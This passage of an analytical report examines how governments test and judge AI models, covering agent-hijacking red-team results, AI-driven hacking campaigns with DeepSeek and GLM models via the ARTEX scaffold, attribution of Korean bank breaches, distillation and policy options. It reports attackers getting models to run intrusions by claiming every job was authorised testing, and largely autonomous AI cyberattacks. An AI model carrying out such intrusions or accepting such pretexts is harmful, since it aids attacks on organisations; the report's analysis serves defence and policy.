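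UK AISI helped write the attacks that raised the hijacking rate from 11% to 81%, and its staff contributed to the study of the Gray Swan competition. Both projects tested commercial models in invented scenarios, not systems that British officials use. They provide useful evidence about methods of attack, but they don't show how a British department would cope with an attack.

### What makes these exercises difficult

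Secrecy can keep agencies from learning about weaknesses in the AI they use. A red team's report on how to hijack an intelligence agency's AI agent would also show an enemy how to do it, so the agency has good reason to classify the report. But a welfare office using the same model may have the same weakness, and its staff may not be allowed to read the report. Agencies could share a general description of the fault and the repair without naming the system or including the text of the attack.

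Classification also restricts who can attack the AI in tests. SABER's plan limits how its research teams and its government team share classified and other sensitive information. Outside specialists can therefore build tools without knowing everything about how the government will use them. This protects secrets but makes it harder for the specialists to find out why a tool failed.

Few people know about AI, hacking and the agency's mission, and fewer also have a security clearance. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules and to set up a reserve of outside experts. Competitions attract hundreds of attackers, but an agency can't show them a secret system. Automated attacks such as CAISI's need fewer people, and SABER aims to develop software that recommends which methods to try. A person still has to judge whether an odd result would matter to the mission.

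Agencies may also be reluctant to share failures. An office that reports a hijacked agent could lose its budget or its permission to use AI, a risk it can avoid by never running an exercise. SCSP's idea of sending findings to Congress would make failures harder to hide, but it might encourage agencies to choose easy targets. Counting how many serious faults an agency has found and repaired would give it less reason to hide them. UK AISI's public report on its own loss of control in July 2026 shows that a government body can disclose an embarrassing failure in some detail.

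Even a thorough exercise can soon become out of date. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini in its AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A hijacking test of an agent that uses Gemini would be weak evidence about the same agent using Grok. The Army's cyber command retrains its agents when necessary and reviews daily and weekly what they may do on their own. If it lets an agent act alone where someone used to approve each step, a hijacking could do more damage even if the model hasn't changed.

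NSPM-11 requires that no company or adversary be able to make major changes to a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing a tested model. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, so they will often make such changes themselves.

An agency could rerun a set of known attacks automatically after every change to the system, and bring back its human red team when it changes the model or gives the agent new powers. The automatic tests would show whether an old weakness had returned, but finding new ones would still require people or an automated system that adapts its attacks to the new version.

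## From test results to an intelligence judgement

CAISI can measure how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits, but before calling the model a threat, an analyst also needs to know who can get hold of it, what they intend, whether they would do just as well with other tools, and what they have already done. Access is easy to establish for an open-weight model, but intentions are much harder because no test of a model can reveal them. Analysts rely instead on intercepted messages, human sources and past behaviour.

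### Added risk

Part of the judgement fits into a simple calculation, which applies the idea of uplift to a particular attacker and goal:

added risk = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

The risk a new model adds is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with it and with the best other model the attacker can get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 32% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with a new Chinese model. If the group would have a 30% chance with the best alternative, the new model adds two percentage points, or two extra break-ins in every 100 attempts. If the best alternative gave the group a 5% chance, the new model would add 27 points. A headline saying that the model gives criminals nearly a one-in-three chance would be true in both cases, but it would leave out how much risk the model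 adds.

This comparison covers a single attempt, but AI can also change how many attempts an attacker makes. Suppose the alternative costs more and needs more supervision, so the group can attack 10 hospitals a month with it and 100 with the new model. It would break into 3 hospitals a month with the alternative and 32 with the new model. The added risk per attempt is still two percentage points, but the number of break-ins is more than ten times as high. For cyberattacks, an analyst should therefore also compare the expected number of successes over a period.

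The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge risk by what Chinese systems can do, not just by how far they trail the best models. CNAS is right that a model several months behind the best can still do serious damage. But ability alone is a weak reason to restrict one model if attackers can download another that is just as good.

### States also use American models

Rival states can also use models built in other countries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for a largely autonomous cyberattack. The report prompted Congress to send letters to Anthropic, Google and a third company, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

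Less than two months earlier, NIST had reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. As long as the group could use Claude, DeepSeek's models may have added little or nothing to what it could do.

Anthropic can monitor how Claude is used and close accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. An analyst comparing the two should count the risk of losing access as one of Claude's disadvantages for an attacker.

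The same difference biases the public record of misuse. Developers' threat reports mostly cover models they host. Misuse of a downloaded model is discovered only if investigators find the attacker's server or traces on a victim's network. A count of published cases could therefore make American models look more widely abused than they are.

In autumn 2026, investigators found several attackers' servers. One attacker had run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and had got into, or taken data from, 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that 13 of the operations used GLM-5.2 and 12 used two DeepSeek models. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks with moderate confidence that the purpose was Chinese intelligence collection. The attacker told the models that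 every job was authorised testing, and none of the models refused.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. The attackers exploited familiar flaws, such as weak passwords, and for at least one target someone had gathered shared passwords beforehand. This resembles the hospital example, in which each attempt is only slightly more likely to work but the attacker can make many more.

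A larger campaign began on 17 October. In 11 days, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a Chinese-made scaffold for hacking, mostly with a DeepSeek model. It also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

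The Vanguard USA's *Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike put the number of compromised organisations at about 140, some of them on moderate-confidence evidence. CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in in only nine cases. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typing commands managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This is one of the few public comparisons of an attacker's work with and without AI, but it measures the number of commands, not their success, and a skilled person's 40 may be better chosen.

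People still directed the work. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points and supplied stolen credentials. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's investigators have seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August, but found no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. Microsoft said that another China-linked group using ARTEX had several times gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

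Some attackers combine American and Chinese products. Deepwatch, a US security company, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek V4 Pro for planning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove that the attackers used an Anthropic model.

One criminal case allows a rough comparison of hacking before and after heavy use of AI. South Korean police arrested seven people accused of hacking about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the alleged ringleader had taught himself to hack from blogs and videos. He began using generative AI extensively only in August, which greatly expanded the operation, the article says. It doesn't name the AI or say how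 many victims came before August, so it supports the claim that AI increased the hacking but can't show by how much.

### Who attacked the South Korean banks?

In their November 2026 report, the House committees call a series of breaches at South Korean banks "an early warning". They describe an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. The public evidence doesn't establish that China attacked the banks, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

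CrowdStrike examined a server used in the attacks and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Because the attacker used ARTEX and wrote prompts in Chinese, CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was likely a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker had also asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data, which fits a financial motive.

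ARTEX is weak evidence of the attackers' nationality because it was available to anyone and can connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as DeepSeek's. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China on the basis of the tool.

The Korean security company Logpresso later traced a Telegram account from the server to an online community created by a Chinese group that attacks websites for hire. Logpresso said the link didn't prove who carried out the breaches, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. The involvement of a group that works for hire would also fit a criminal explanation at least as well as a government one.

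The attacks then spread. VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn* reports that 37 financial institutions had reported 40 intrusions by 3 November, but that it wasn't clear whether ARTEX had played a part in all of them. Regulators detected millions of scans on 21 October, mostly from North Korean internet addresses. But a Korean official said that attackers can disguise their addresses, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). The same people may not have carried out all the breaches.

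The early breaches are good evidence that someone apparently outside government can use Chinese open-weight models to steal from banks. They are weak evidence of what Beijing intends, and they don't show how much DeepSeek's model added, since the attacker also had Grok.

### Distillation and forecasts

An analyst who wants to forecast China's AI progress needs to know where it comes from. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it makes development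 much faster and cheaper.

If they are right, forecasters can't simply extrapolate from Chinese models' past progress. New American abilities would tend to reappear in Chinese models some months later, and Chinese progress would slow if American companies blocked the copying or kept their best models private. Suppose a Chinese company trails by six months with distillation and would trail by nine without it. Cutting off its access would push its future models towards a nine-month lag but wouldn't affect the models already online. Forecasters most need to know how many months distillation saves, but the agencies' summary doesn't estimate this.

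Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the progress in Chinese models. For example, GLM-5.3's training included practice on cyber tasks, which a company can run without an American model. Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, so a Chinese model that clearly led in some important ability would be evidence of another source of progress.

In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may be counting later versions of DeepSeek's models, or some of the dates may be wrong. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it wouldn't require the secret routes they describe. Neither problem refutes the main accusation,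 but outsiders can't check it without the American companies' records.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which does not mean it ordered them. When the US Treasury Secretary raised similar allegations in July, Chinese experts called such claims groundless in *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times. The article attributes the allegations to American anxiety but offers no technical rebuttal.

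### Military use

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined patents, purchasing records and research papers from China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its defence industry. Haver found that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely adapted foreign models, including those from Meta and OpenAI, and Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, for intelligence work. Military researchers and civilian colleagues had used one of Meta's Llama models to build a system for analysing public information, but they also warned that existing language models made up too much to be used directly.

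The evidence gets weaker as claims get closer to actual operations. Haver thinks the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, but this rests on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied one. Haver notes that contractors have reason to exaggerate, and a patent shows only that someone had an idea. It remains unclear how widely the PLA will use these tools and how well they will work.

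The uses Haver describes include summarising reports, processing satellite images and giving early warning. CAISI's public tests of hacking and biology measure none of these, so they are a poor guide to how useful a model would be to a military analyst. The political slant that worries foreign users could also hurt the PLA. Haver warns that models trained to follow Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence less objective.

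The House report's annex on Zhipu (Z.ai) and the PLA's Cyberspace Force takes up less than a page of the public version, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's contents list. An analyst judging such a link should consider each step separately, because a purchase request shows only that the force wanted a model and a delivery shows only that it had one. Showing what the model was for requires evidence of use.

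### Stating likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts follow a common standard for wording their judgements, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its 2015 version gives each expression of likelihood a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
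| Almost certain | 95–99% |

If the distillation advisory follows this scale, "likely" government awareness leaves a 20–45% chance that Beijing didn't know.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. CrowdStrike likewise used "likely" in one sentence of its judgement about the Korean attacker and "moderate confidence" in the next. Analysts also have to describe their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations.

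CAISI's reports measure models and don't follow this format. In its July 2026 assessment, NIST states that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities "are similar to those of Opus 4.6". An analyst writing in December might turn that into the following judgement, though another might choose different probabilities:

> GLM-5.2 is very likely about as capable as Opus 4.6 at short cyber tasks. Confidence in this judgement is high, because British and American testers reached it using different sets of tasks. Chinese intelligence services are likely to use GLM-5.2 or its successors against weakly defended networks in the coming year. Confidence is moderate, because investigators have linked one such campaign to Chinese intelligence but have not identified the people behind it. GLM-5.2 is unlikely to give those services access to networks they couldn't break into with other available models. Confidence is low,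 because nobody has published a comparison of their results with and without it.

Only the first paragraph is based on test scores. The second depends on observed behaviour and the third on what else the services could use, so a reader can accept the test scores and still dispute the other two paragraphs.

### Political pressure

The directive also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, so the rule doesn't bind it, and the head of its parent department uses its findings to promote American products.

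Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statements about the first DeepSeek evaluation were stronger than the findings. According to NIST's summary, the models' security weaknesses and censorship "may pose a risk". Lutnick wrote on X that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*). CAISI's tests didn't address control, since CAISI ran downloaded weights, which DeepSeek can't change or switch off.

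Press coverage can make the difference even harder to see. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* attributes the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. NIST's announcement attributes that exact phrase to Lutnick, although NIST uses a very similar one to describe CAISI's duties.

NIST's own summary contains some spin. One heading says that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the evidence under it covers only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. The full evaluation was more careful. Its researchers stressed that the results depended on how they had set up the tests and called for wider testing, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, but Lutnick mentioned neither point.

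CAISI's best defence is that it publishes its methods. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it listed the hardware, settings and token budgets, so sceptics can repeat the public tests. It has also published results that didn't suit Lutnick's message, such as V4 Pro's lower running costs on most benchmarks. But this openness is a better defence of CAISI's measurements than of its choice of what to measure.

Turnover among directors is another reason for concern. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of ties to Anthropic, and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. Staff may well have become more cautious about publishing unwelcome results, though the turnover doesn't show that anyone altered one.

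Politicians can have reasons to overstate or understate a rival's AI capabilities. In 2025 Lutnick wanted to show that America was far ahead. In 2026 the House committees, arguing for restrictions, wrote that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cyber. Both claims could have been fair when they were made, since Chinese models improved a great deal in between. But Qian argues that American views of the race are based more on anxiety than on benchmarks, and that people often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

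### What governments could do

The mildest response is to keep testing and to set standards that any model must meet. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The U.S. Senate's proposed *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report to Congress on China's advanced AI within 180 days and then annually for three years. Testing costs little compared with replacing software, and it gives buyers evidence about a model whatever country it comes from. But an annual report would miss most of the models released between reports, and no test can rule out a backdoor.

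Another option is to make companies responsible for the models they host. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have given companies that profit from a cheap model a reason to check it. But nobody can honestly guarantee that any language model is secure, so the rule might have worked as a ban. Officials who feared that the order would stifle innovation got it dropped.

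They also defeated a proposal to add more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. Straight Arrow News reports that a listing would have barred Americans from using the companies' software without a licence. Yet Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans have kept downloading its models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, objected that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a duopoly. Both companies stand to gain from such restrictions, but the security concerns could still be valid.

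The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies counter distillation by looking for suspicious accounts, sharing what they find and subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers. This could slow rivals without restricting what Americans may use. But altered answers would harm legitimate customers wrongly suspected of copying, and those customers might never find out.

The House committees also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which Uren considers the report's best idea. There is demand for such models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on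 the House's China committee, also wants to compete. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but criminals and foreign spies could download it too. If it were better than the Chinese models at hacking, it would add to the risk of misuse.

The most restrictive policy in the committees' report is to exclude Chinese models from government systems. The committees want to extend the federal ban on DeepSeek to all Chinese-developed models, including those used in contract work, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for these models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

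The argument for acting early rests partly on what happened with Huawei. A House committee warned about the Chinese company's telecoms equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Governments also hold unusually sensitive data and can usually afford another model, so even a small chance that a model has a backdoor may justify banning its use for sensitive work.

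The case for a ban is weaker for ordinary tasks. A blanket ban would exclude models that did well in security tests, such as Kimi K2.5, and could deprive defenders of useful tools such as GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face. The South Korean breaches are not a good argument for a ban, because it wouldn't stop attackers from downloading the same models.
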